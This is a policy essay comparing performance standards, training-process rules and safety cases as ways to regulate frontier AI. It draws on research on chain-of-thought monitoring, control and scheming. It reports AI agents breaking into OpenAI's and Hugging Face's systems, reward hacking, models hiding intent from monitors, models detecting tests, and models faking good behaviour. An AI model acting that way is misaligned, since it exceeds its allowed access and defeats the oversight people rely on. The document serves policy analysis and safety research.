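Testers can make their tests more like real use by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and later found in 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming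 that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, though it did better on most of the behaviours that changed substantially.

Measuring rarer misbehaviour requires more samples or a more efficient way of sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards the bad behaviour, counts how often it occurs, and corrects for the steering. This takes far fewer trials than ordinary sampling, but the tester has to alter the model's internal activity. A developer that allows testing only without access to the model's internals would therefore have to give up some secrecy.

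### A draft rule for Developers A and B

A behaviour rule might read as follows:

*A developer may offer a model to the public only if the model gives users a false account of its own work in at most 10 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. An independent tester measures the rate before release, using conversations and a grading method that the developer has not seen, and measures it again on real conversations afterwards.*

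This approach treats the two developers more equally than the rules considered so far. It covers Developer B, which the state laws miss because B used less compute. A does not have to disclose its written principles, and B does not have to explain where its teacher model came from. Each takes one test per release, instead of 200 for A and 60 for B.

Deciding which models pass is difficult. Suppose the tester forecasts a rate of 4 per 100,000 for both models. If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of five, the real rate is between 0.8 and 20, so either model might break the rule. The tester could require a forecast of 2 or less, which would block some acceptable models, or let both through and rely on the second measurement, which comes after the public has started using them.

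Some unequal burdens also remain. If A has run a chatbot for years and B is new, the tester has realistic conversations for A but may have to use public ones for B, and Williams and colleagues found that tests using public conversations were less accurate. If A releases one model a year while B updates its model every three weeks, B takes about 17 times as many tests. Automated tests may be cheap enough that the extra ones don't matter much.

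### What can go wrong with performance standards

The draft rule is workable because the misbehaviour it covers is fairly mild and common enough to count. State laws on frontier AI are mainly about catastrophes, and a legislature that can't set a numerical limit for those will probably describe one in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that company thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right worry about biological weapons but are not precise enough to enforce consistently. Hadfield and Clark's own example has the same weakness. Their private regulators would need to provide "high confidence" that a model resists "state-of-the-art" attempts to get help with biological weapons, and a group of experts would decide what those words meant.

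Politics also makes numerical standards hard to set. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites a survey of officials who help write American building codes, in which only 20% were comfortable specifying an acceptable number of deaths.

Measurement can be very expensive too. May notes that regulators might save money writing performance standards but then spend more enforcing them. Sometimes regulators also lack the data to set a standard. American meat inspectors enforce a limit on Salmonella, but when May wrote, they couldn't enforce their criteria for E. coli because nobody had the data to set a proper standard. Frontier AI seems to be in a similar position, with a usable test for cyberattacks and nothing comparable for biological weapons.

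Cary Coglianese, who helped to define management-based regulation, describes further problems in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). Companies can cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests. They can also "teach to the test", meeting the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best. RL makes this unusually easy, because a developer that obtains the regulator's grader, or builds a good imitation, can train its model to score well on that grader whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. Any developer could do this, but it would suit B, which uses RL heavily.

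Coglianese also warns of tunnel vision. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so they left them open, which put children at risk again. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to open them too. A rule that only counted harmful answers would have the same flaw, since a model that refused everything would pass. The Chinese standard avoids this by also limiting needless refusals.

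The most serious problem for frontier AI is that the harm may be too rare to observe. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, and that risk estimates are especially weak for improbable but enormous events. Regulators can count traffic deaths and adjust a speed limit, but for catastrophes they have to regulate a proxy, such as a score on a simulated cyberattack. The rule is then only as good as the proxy is at predicting the harm. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) wants governments to examine how they would enforce each alternative before choosing, but he does not conclude that they should avoid performance-based rules.

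### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand is an example of a government that set results and neglected enforcement. Its Building Act 1991, and a building code in force from January 1993, replaced prescriptive rules with performance requirements. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders could use new designs and materials if someone judged that the result would meet the code.

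From the mid-1990s, builders in New Zealand put up many Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves and a continuous outer cladding over timber frames, often without a gap for water to drain. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean. Rain got in through cracks and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the timber, which was often untreated. Layton cites a 2009 PwC study that estimated that about 42,000 homes were failing (with a range of 22,000 to 89,000) and that dealing with them would cost NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* mentions estimates of up to NZ$33 billion.

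Local councils or private certifiers were supposed to check that buildings met the code. May describes how badly these checks failed. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction, and the code had little detail on keeping out moisture. Neither the councils nor the certifiers could judge the new cladding systems. Developers could choose where to build and who would certify the work, which encouraged a race to the bottom. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) report in *Weathertight buildings* that many people see the episode as the standard example of how not to regulate by performance.

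Defenders reply that setting results was a sound idea and that verification failed. The bluntest version, in the trade magazine Building Today, is that not one leaky building complied with the code. This is a weak defence, because a code is of little use if thousands of buildings can break it unnoticed. May offers the better defence that similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Both of New Zealand's main inquiries also supported keeping the performance-based approach. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* records that the system that replaced the old one in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based. Layton adds that the repair bill is not the cost of the reform, and thinks it just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm.

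The defenders are probably right that the performance-based code did not cause the leaks, but their reply concedes a lot, because a government that switches to this kind of code needs better inspectors. An inspector with modest training can see whether a wall has a drainage gap, but judging whether a new kind of wall will stay dry for decades takes expertise. New Zealand relied on worse inspectors after the switch. Vancouver's officials, by contrast, stopped builders from using the cladding until they had updated the code.

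New Zealand's experience bears on Hadfield and Clark's proposal and on the licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act. New Zealand's private certifiers also needed government approval, and the agency responsible approved people who weren't capable of doing the job. Licensing private regulators works only if the government can measure results well enough to distinguish good regulators from bad ones. Even with thousands of rotting houses to learn from, New Zealand took about a decade to replace the system. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk would need to discover that its tests were inadequate before a catastrophe happened.

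## The case for regulating particular training steps

Regulators who doubt their tests of finished models could instead check how developers train those models. Medicines regulators already inspect factories as well as testing pills. For frontier AI, the main candidates are rules requiring developers to filter hazardous data, keep records, avoid directly training a model's written reasoning, and keep training secure and under human control.

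### Why look at training at all

Some hazards arise in training and may not show in the product. A model can pick up a trait that no test covers, or detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

An AI model can also cause harm before its release. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was running internally spent several days breaking into the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not cover agents like these.

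Process rules are also fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company ran a filter or kept a log without judging whether the model is safe. Even Schuett and colleagues, who would start mainly with broad principles, accept that regulators could already write some requirements as specific rules.

Competition is another reason to regulate particular training steps. Some training choices make a model better but harder to oversee, and a company that avoids them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, argues that readable reasoning benefits the public as well as the company, so companies left to themselves will give up too much of it. A rule that binds every developer reduces the pressure to do so.

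### Filtering hazardous data

A law could require developers to remove certain material from their training data, such as detailed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. Schuett and colleagues include data controls and audits among the nine safety practices they consider for regulation.

The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. If the model never learned that knowledge, an attacker has less to recover, but could still supply the missing documents or let the model search for them.

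Controlling training data has had mixed results as a safety tool. The filters that disappointed Google DeepMind targeted bad behaviour, which is probably harder to recognise than a laboratory protocol. But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warns that good behaviour learned from carefully chosen data may not survive later training. If developers push a model hard enough towards difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to reach them. A rule on pretraining data therefore offers little assurance about how a model will behave after a lot of RL.

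Suppose a rule requires developers to filter hazardous material from their training data. Developer A collects its own pretraining data, so it can filter all of it once. Developer B started from a distilled model, which was trained on a teacher model's answers. If the rule covers only pretraining data, B may have almost nothing to filter, even though its model could have learned hazardous knowledge from those answers. If the rule requires B to show that no hazardous material entered the pipeline at any point, B may be unable to comply, because it can't inspect the teacher's data.

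Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data would also be awkward for Anthropic, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights. Unless Anthropic trained two models, the vetted biologists who use Mythos would also get a model without that knowledge.

### Keeping records of data and training changes

European law already requires developers to document their training. A stricter rule would make them keep a dated log of what went into each training run, what the graders could see, and what changed during training.

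The best evidence for such a rule is a mistake at OpenAI. The company tries not to grade its models' reasoning during RL, but discovered that it had done so by accident. It then built a system to detect this kind of error automatically and used it to scan earlier training runs. OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's reviewer was largely reassured, writing in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. Mowshowitz, citing Anthropic's own risk report, writes that Anthropic may also have trained on its models' reasoning by accident. If companies can break their own rules without noticing, a regulator is unlikely to notice either unless somebody kept good records.

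Outsiders had no records to consult when they argued over GPT-6 Astra's design. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", meaning that it processes the same text several times before writing anything. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that researchers use "depth" for how far a model can think in a single step. More depth lets a model do more of its thinking out of sight. Some safety researchers were horrified. A few hours later, Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and several critics calmed down.

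Outsiders had to take this on trust. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the episode to arguing about a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. Ball wants independent experts to examine developers' architecture choices and report to the government and the public.

A record-keeping rule is about as technique-neutral as a process rule can be, because every pipeline has steps that a developer can write down. The workload still varies, since Developer A has one long pretraining run to describe, while Developer B has to describe ongoing changes to its RL tasks and graders, as well as a teacher model it may know very little about.

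### Leaving the model's reasoning alone

Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs that the reasoning model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a valuable but fragile opportunity. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to the paper in a personal capacity.

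"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. The first is that a model has to think out loud on hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer architecture, which can do only a limited number of steps of computation before it produces a token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. The second is that models often write down their thoughts on easier tasks, even though they don't need to. This is a much weaker basis for safety, because a model that tends to think out loud might stop.

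What developers grade during RL also matters. A model gains directly from making its reasoning look innocent only if the grader scores that reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in models that were cheating at tasks. This failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intent.

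A natural rule, then, is that developers shouldn't train against the reasoning that overseers rely on. OpenAI has voluntarily tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model. Pachocki explains that the company hid that model's reasoning from users mainly to avoid future pressure to make the reasoning look nice.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can read their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They do not propose a ban, and they say a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve today's kind of reasoning could get in the way of better safety methods. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak similarly called measurement "robustly good" and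 most other policy interventions in this area complicated.

Their caution looks wise given how quickly the evidence has changed. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, and that further post-training (training after the pretraining stage) reduced their control. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that RL and model-generated data can increase this control. They also found that better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without writing anything down. Models' control over their reasoning and their ability to work without writing it down are both imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A legislature that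 had relied on the March result might have treated extra RL as harmless.

Reasoning is also getting harder to separate from everything else a model does. Pachocki writes that models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and talking to people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of those interactions. A ban would need a legal definition of "reasoning" that still made sense for such models.

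The ban's effect depends on how broadly it applies. A narrow version, which only stops RL graders from scoring the reasoning, would mainly burden developers that reward good reasoning steps. A broad version would forbid any training on reasoning text, including the published form of OpenAI's deliberative alignment and the fine-tuning that DeepSeek used to make its model's reasoning readable. It might barely affect Developer A, but it would cause serious problems for Developer B if B's model learned to reason by copying its teacher model.

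### Security and human approval during training

Some rules would govern training conditions. They might require developers to isolate models from outside networks, limit who can access the weights, and have a named person approve each training run and each new permission for AI agents that work on it. Pachocki makes a similar case, arguing that people must remain part of the process as AI does more AI research and calling for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

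The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for regulating particular training steps, because the agents reached systems they should never have been able to reach. Pachocki observes that they respected the boundary against manipulating people but crossed others. Training had given them some restraint, but not enough to make technical limits on their access unnecessary.

Security rules mostly let developers choose their training method, but approval rules, like tests for each release, would burden B more if it updates its model every few weeks. The person signing B's approvals may stop reading them carefully. Approval also slows a company more if it has automated its research, because agents that could work through the night must wait for a human, though that delay is arguably the purpose of the rule.

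Security can conflict with outside scrutiny as well. Pachocki mentions that preventing distillation was a secondary reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model. A rule requiring every developer to hide its models' reasoning would protect trade secrets and hinder companies like B, but it would also stop users from noticing and reporting problems in that reasoning.

### When the law freezes a method

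If a legislature had made RLHF compulsory in 2023, when it was the standard way to train an assistant, developers would now have to pay people to compare answers whether or not this did any good. Pachocki credits RLHF with a key role in early assistants, but writes that an AI now usually does the grading. DeepSeek's experiment with RL on checkable tasks used no human preferences, so it would have been illegal unless DeepSeek had added RLHF.

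A rule requiring RLHF might also have undermined a rule protecting readable reasoning, even though each looks sensible on its own. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for answers that please a judge can put indirect pressure on its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

A ban can also fail in the opposite way, by missing other routes to the same result. After the news about Astra, a legislature might have banned recurrent depth. A developer could then build an ordinary model with more layers, which also lets the model do more reasoning before it writes. Or the developer could improve pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity (a measure equivalent to pretraining loss) consistently do more without written reasoning.

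OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to its architecture. Mowshowitz doubts this because the decline was larger than past trends would suggest, but he still thinks greater capability caused much of it. Much of the decline would therefore have happened even under a ban on recurrent depth. Mowshowitz would still accept a flat ban on a technique if it was so tempting that nothing else would prevent a race to the bottom. That is a fair argument for a crude rule in an emergency, though lawmakers would need to keep revising it.

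### Naming the property instead

Defenders of process rules reasonably reply that a law can name the property it is meant to preserve and let developers choose the technique. To rewrite a ban on a training step this way, a drafter identifies what the step would damage, finds a way to measure the damage, and sets a limit on it. Here are two versions of the rule on reasoning.

*Technique version: A developer may not train a model on the content of its reasoning.*

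*Property version: A developer may not put a model to work, inside or outside the company, unless a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions catches at least 90% of misbehaviour in an independent test and wrongly flags at most 5% of harmless work.*

Suppose A's graders have only ever looked at final answers, but A's heavy pretraining has produced a model that can do a lot without writing anything down. The monitor catches 160 of 200 staged cases of misbehaviour by this model. B trained its model to copy a teacher model's reasoning, then added a training stage to make the reasoning more informative, and the monitor catches 186 of 200 cases. The monitor stays under the false-alarm limit for both models.

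| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique version** | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| **Property version** | Fails, with 80% caught | Passes, with 93% caught |

The technique version approves the model that is harder to oversee. If the numbers were different, B's heavy RL might have made its model better at disguising its reasoning, and A might have passed instead. The technique version would produce the same result in either case.

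B's extra training stage has a real counterpart in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about the model's output. The paper tests this method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors: one after training to shorten it, one after training against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method restored most or all of the lost usefulness in each model. A broad ban on training a model's reasoning would forbid this method.

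Under the property version, A has several ways to fix its model. It could add a similar stage or, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, go back to an earlier version from the same training run. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions another option, training a second model to translate the reasoning into text that monitors can follow.

The property version needs a workable measurement, and several exist. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 93% of bad cases and leaves alone 95% of harmless ones scores about 0.88, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI released most of its tests and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*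 (2026). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a cheaper method, in which any capable language model can grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps that lead to the answer). These measures can also compare quite different training methods. For example, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one set of scores for SFT, RL and a form of distillation.

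But a property rule is an outcome-based rule about oversight, so it has the usual problems of testing. With 200 cases, B's true rate could be from about 89% to 96%, and some rates in that range would fail the rule. The tester would need about 800 cases to narrow the range to between 91% and 95%. Worse, a developer could train its model against the test's monitor, as it could with any grader, and OpenAI's experiment with bad thoughts suggests that the model might then learn to hide its intent.

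A property rule therefore probably also needs a small process rule that forbids training against the test's monitor, and records that let an inspector check compliance. This narrower ban would still allow useful research. For example, Bakker and Anwar (2026) stress in their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable* that their method uses no monitor.

Legislators would still have to decide which property the law should specify. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks chains of thought are too brittle to build safety on and opposes making their legibility a principle. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, agrees but says that monitorability must survive. He expects it to come from tools that read a model's internal activity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies that the chain of thought is the best tool available and that losing it would be a tragedy. A rule about monitorability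 in general could accommodate all three views, because a developer could comply through readable reasoning, internal monitoring or both. But compliance would be harder to test, since the regulator would have to judge whether an unfamiliar kind of monitor worked.

A property rule also can't be enforced until somebody sets a numerical pass mark. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that it will not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned, but it doesn't give the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks developers should agree on shared bounds and calls this a "non-trivial problem".

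## The case for making each developer write and defend its own plan

A regulator that can't settle on a pass mark or a training step to require can ask each developer to propose and defend its own safety measures. Most current frontier AI laws do this to some degree. The theory comes from older industries, such as food and chemicals, where companies worked in too many different ways for one set of instructions to fit them all and inspectors couldn't easily measure the harm.

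### When plans work better than rules or tests

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that the case for management-based regulation is strongest when the government can't measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, at a reasonable cost, and the companies differ or their technology changes considerably. If the government can measure the harm, it can set a performance standard. If the companies are alike and their technology is fairly stable, it can require a particular technology.

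Meat inspection is one example. American inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which doesn't detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each company must map its production process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and record what it does when something exceeds the limit. The company chooses the limits and the methods. Its plan doesn't need advance approval, but inspectors can later find it inadequate. The Salmonella limit for meat supplements these plans rather than replacing them, because laboratories test only a few samples and some meat has to ship before the results are back.

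Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the answer to the first question is mostly no. The answer to the second is less clear, since frontier developers use the same broad ingredients and are probably more alike than a slaughterhouse and a fish cannery. But their technology changes. Within a few years, they went from paying people to compare answers to having AI models do most of the grading.

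A plan helps only if the company has a reason to make a good one and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if it loses money. P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ is the expected penalty for planning but not following through. (An expected penalty is roughly the size of the penalty times the chance of getting caught.) The company carries out its plan if

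M > −P₂

and makes a plan in the first place if

E(M) − C > −P₁

where E(M) is the payoff it expects before it knows what the plan will contain.

Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. Its expected value to the company is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a safety improvement that costs $2 million, which the regulator would force the company to make. The expected value falls to −$100,000, and the company would rather not plan. A law that makes companies follow their plans without making them plan properly can therefore lead to less planning.

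The American state laws require both, but P₂ looks low. If a safeguard would delay a launch and cost a developer $20 million, a first fine of at most $1 million wouldn't make the developer add it, even if it was certain to get caught. Bad publicity and later fines might change its decision. A developer could also choose not to look very hard for risks that would be expensive to fix.

Regulators also have to decide how much detail to demand. Massachusetts tells companies to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a company's operating procedures must cover, from the first startup to emergency shutdown. A more detailed rule is easier to enforce but removes some of the flexibility that made plans attractive.

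### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this theory to AI. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule about a method or a result. A leash gives the system room to move, but someone has to hold it. The company's managers and engineers do that, and the regulator checks that they do.

Their main argument is that AI systems differ too much, including in how they are trained, for fixed rules to work. Choices about data, architecture and training settings can all change how a model behaves, so they think uniform design standards, and even uniform performance tests, are unrealistic. A simple rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes, and the ban may stop developers from finding out.

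Under this approach, a company would document what its system is for, how it could fail and whom it could harm. It would then set procedures for its engineers, check whether those procedures work, and revise them. Regulators could inspect the training records, and outside auditors could review the plan. Oversight would become stricter after problems. If a particular training setup was known to leak sensitive information, for example, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the plan. Companies using that setup would have a heavier burden because of the setup's record, not because a regulator preferred another method.

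Coglianese and Crum also show how a rule can address a training technique without requiring it. Developers can train a medical model on extra information from experts, such as where radiologists look when they read a scan. This can help, but it is expensive and doesn't always work. A management-based rule would make companies consider the technique and explain whether and how they should use it. This seems to be the paper's most useful idea for regulating developers with different pipelines. A regulator could ask Developers A and B how each keeps hazardous knowledge out of its model, or why it doesn't need to, without requiring either to filter its data in a set way.

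Supporters of developer-written plans would keep fixed rules for problems that are already well understood. For instance, a law might require a chatbot to give a crisis line's contact details when someone asks for self-harm instructions.

The argument from variety is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum's main examples are self-driving cars, social media and classification software, which have little in common. Frontier models are much more alike, so it makes sense to test all of them for their ability to help with a cyberattack. The leash metaphor also has a weakness, because the company holding the leash often profits from lengthening it. Coglianese and Crum want audits because they accept that companies may just "go through the motions".

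### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with principles and adding rules later, which is one way to phase in a requirement that each developer write and defend its own plan. The first principle might be a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. To supervise compliance closely, regulators might require a safety case before each major release, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would also urgently build up their own expertise.

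The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and events since 2024 have been kinder to some of them than to others.

| Assumption | Evidence since 2024 | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks are poorly understood and change quickly** | Agents that OpenAI ran internally broke into Hugging Face. Findings on how RL affects models' control over their written reasoning changed within eight months. | Well |
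| **Many safety practices are immature** | Filtering fine-tuning data often worked poorly at Google DeepMind. OpenAI graded its models' reasoning by accident. | Well, though some measurements have improved |
| **Developers are best placed to invent safety practices** | Developers' own researchers did much of the new work on forecasting misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning. | Well |
| **Developers' incentives differ from the public interest** | OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. | Well |
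| **Regulators lack expertise and information** | European and American officials can now get documents that the public doesn't see. | Weaker on information, unclear on expertise |
| **Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules** | The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and audits in Illinois start in 2028. | Barely tested |
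| **Developers can cope with uncertain rules** | The main duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Europe's threshold depends on compute. | Well for the largest companies |

Schuett and colleagues admit that assuming developers put profit before safety supports both sides. The public couldn't trust such developers to choose their own methods, but the developers would also look for ways around detailed rules.

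The most important assumption, that regulators can judge a developer's plan well, also has the least evidence behind it. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge whether a safety practice is adequate than to specify one. That is plausible for a familiar practice, but with a new training method, an official may need to know nearly as much to spot the flaw in a developer's argument as to write a rule. New Zealand's building inspectors failed at a similar task, judging other people's designs.

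American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later moving towards principles. Schuett and colleagues say that starting with rules might suit frontier AI if policymakers could already describe adequate safety measures, people outside the companies could improve those measures as well as people inside them, and legal certainty were a major aim. They don't think these conditions hold yet.

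### What goes into a safety case

A safety case makes a developer explain why its evidence is good enough. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It spread after a series of industrial accidents, when critics argued that design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

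Two papers from 2024 adapted safety cases to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) set out the main kinds of argument, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) described how companies and regulators could use safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year. Its researchers then sketched two examples, one arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks and the other that a developer can keep a model under control.

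Buhl and colleagues illustrate the parts of a safety case with an invented model. The **top claim** is that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The **setting** describes the model and how people will use it. In the example, anyone with a free account can reach the model through the developer's service, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The **sub-claims** break the top claim into pieces small enough to check, in this case that the model lacks each of several dangerous abilities. The **evidence** includes test results, a report from outside attackers and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.

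No practical test can show that a disaster has a one in 10 million chance of happening, so a safety case with that as its top claim depends on the argument that a model without certain abilities can't cause the disaster. Reviewers therefore have to examine the reasoning as well as the test results. For example, OpenAI's estimate of how often attackers can hijack GPT-6 Astra is evidence, but in a safety case OpenAI would also have to explain why that rate is low enough for a particular use.

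The last part is a list of **doubts** that could defeat the argument. The reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the developer has answered them. Clymer and colleagues don't want to leave raising doubts to the developer, so they recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Regulators would read both the developer's case and the risk case, much as a court hears two sides. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. This objection doesn't answer the basic worry that a developer arguing for its own product may leave out the most awkward facts.

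### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to. Clymer and colleagues call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. (They add a fourth, for the more distant future, in which people rely on the advice of a trustworthy AI.)

To argue inability, a developer has a red team (people who attack a system to test it) list the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage before it could cause the harm. The model must fail these tasks even after the testers have fine-tuned it on worked examples, which might reveal a hidden ability. The developer still has to argue that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, that the model won't gain it later,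 and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. A wide safety margin makes all three claims easier to defend.

Clymer and colleagues thought these tests could provide strong evidence but would stop doing so as models became more capable. For cyberattacks, this has already happened with frontier models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a corporate network, so neither developer can claim that its model is unable to do it.

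In a control argument, a developer assumes that users, and perhaps the model itself, will try their best to get around the safeguards, and tries to show that they would fail. The argument works only if the weights are secure, so a developer that lets people download them can't use it. Any claim that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5.1 has to be a control argument, because the two differ only in their safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in shows how such an argument can fail.

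In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and that the safeguards might not stop it. The developer tests the model's behaviour in many situations and argues that it will behave the same way in use. But users may try harder than testers to make it misbehave, and it may misbehave on a rare input that never came up in testing. The model might also be faking good behaviour until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental advances in research.

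Developers already publish pieces of such arguments in system cards and research papers. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment could reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% of cases to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an implicit argument that the remaining 1% is a risk the developer accepts. A reviewer of a full safety case would want to know why 1% was acceptable, and how much of the drop came from the model recognising the test.

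Feakins and colleagues also criticize how AI researchers have adapted safety cases, arguing that most of the AI versions depend on tests of the finished model. When engineers argue that an aircraft is safe, they cite the design decisions that made a crash less likely as well as the test results. A proper safety case would start before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

This criticism is persuasive, but it makes it harder for a regulator to treat every method equally. A regulator can give every developer the same final test, but the evidence from development will differ with each pipeline.

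### One claim argued by two developers

Suppose Developers A and B want to offer their models through their own services to people with verified accounts, while keeping the weights on their own servers. The regulator has set one top claim for both:

*For the next six months, at most 2 in every 1,000 determined attempts to use this model for a complete attack on a company network will succeed.*

An auditor could test this directly. If 1,500 independent attempts all failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 2 in 1,000. But skilled attackers are expensive and might need days for each attempt, so both developers split the claim into parts and test those.

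Their tests produce the same results. Without safeguards, each model completes the attack in 30% of attempts. Attackers get past the model's refusals 5% of the time. A separate filter, which looks for signs of an attack in users' conversations, misses 10% of attempts. Multiplying these gives

0.30 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0015

or 1.5 successes in every 1,000 attempts. Both developers seem to meet the limit, but each has to defend its numbers differently.

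**Ability.** The testers fine-tuned each model on demonstrations by human experts. Clymer and colleagues call this the current gold standard for bringing out hidden abilities, but warn that a model may know ways of doing a task that the demonstrations don't contain. This is a bigger worry for B, because its RL rewarded any strategy that worked, even one no person would have thought of. So B should also try to bring out the ability with RL. If that raises the 30% to 60%, B's overall rate doubles to 3 in 1,000 and its claim fails.

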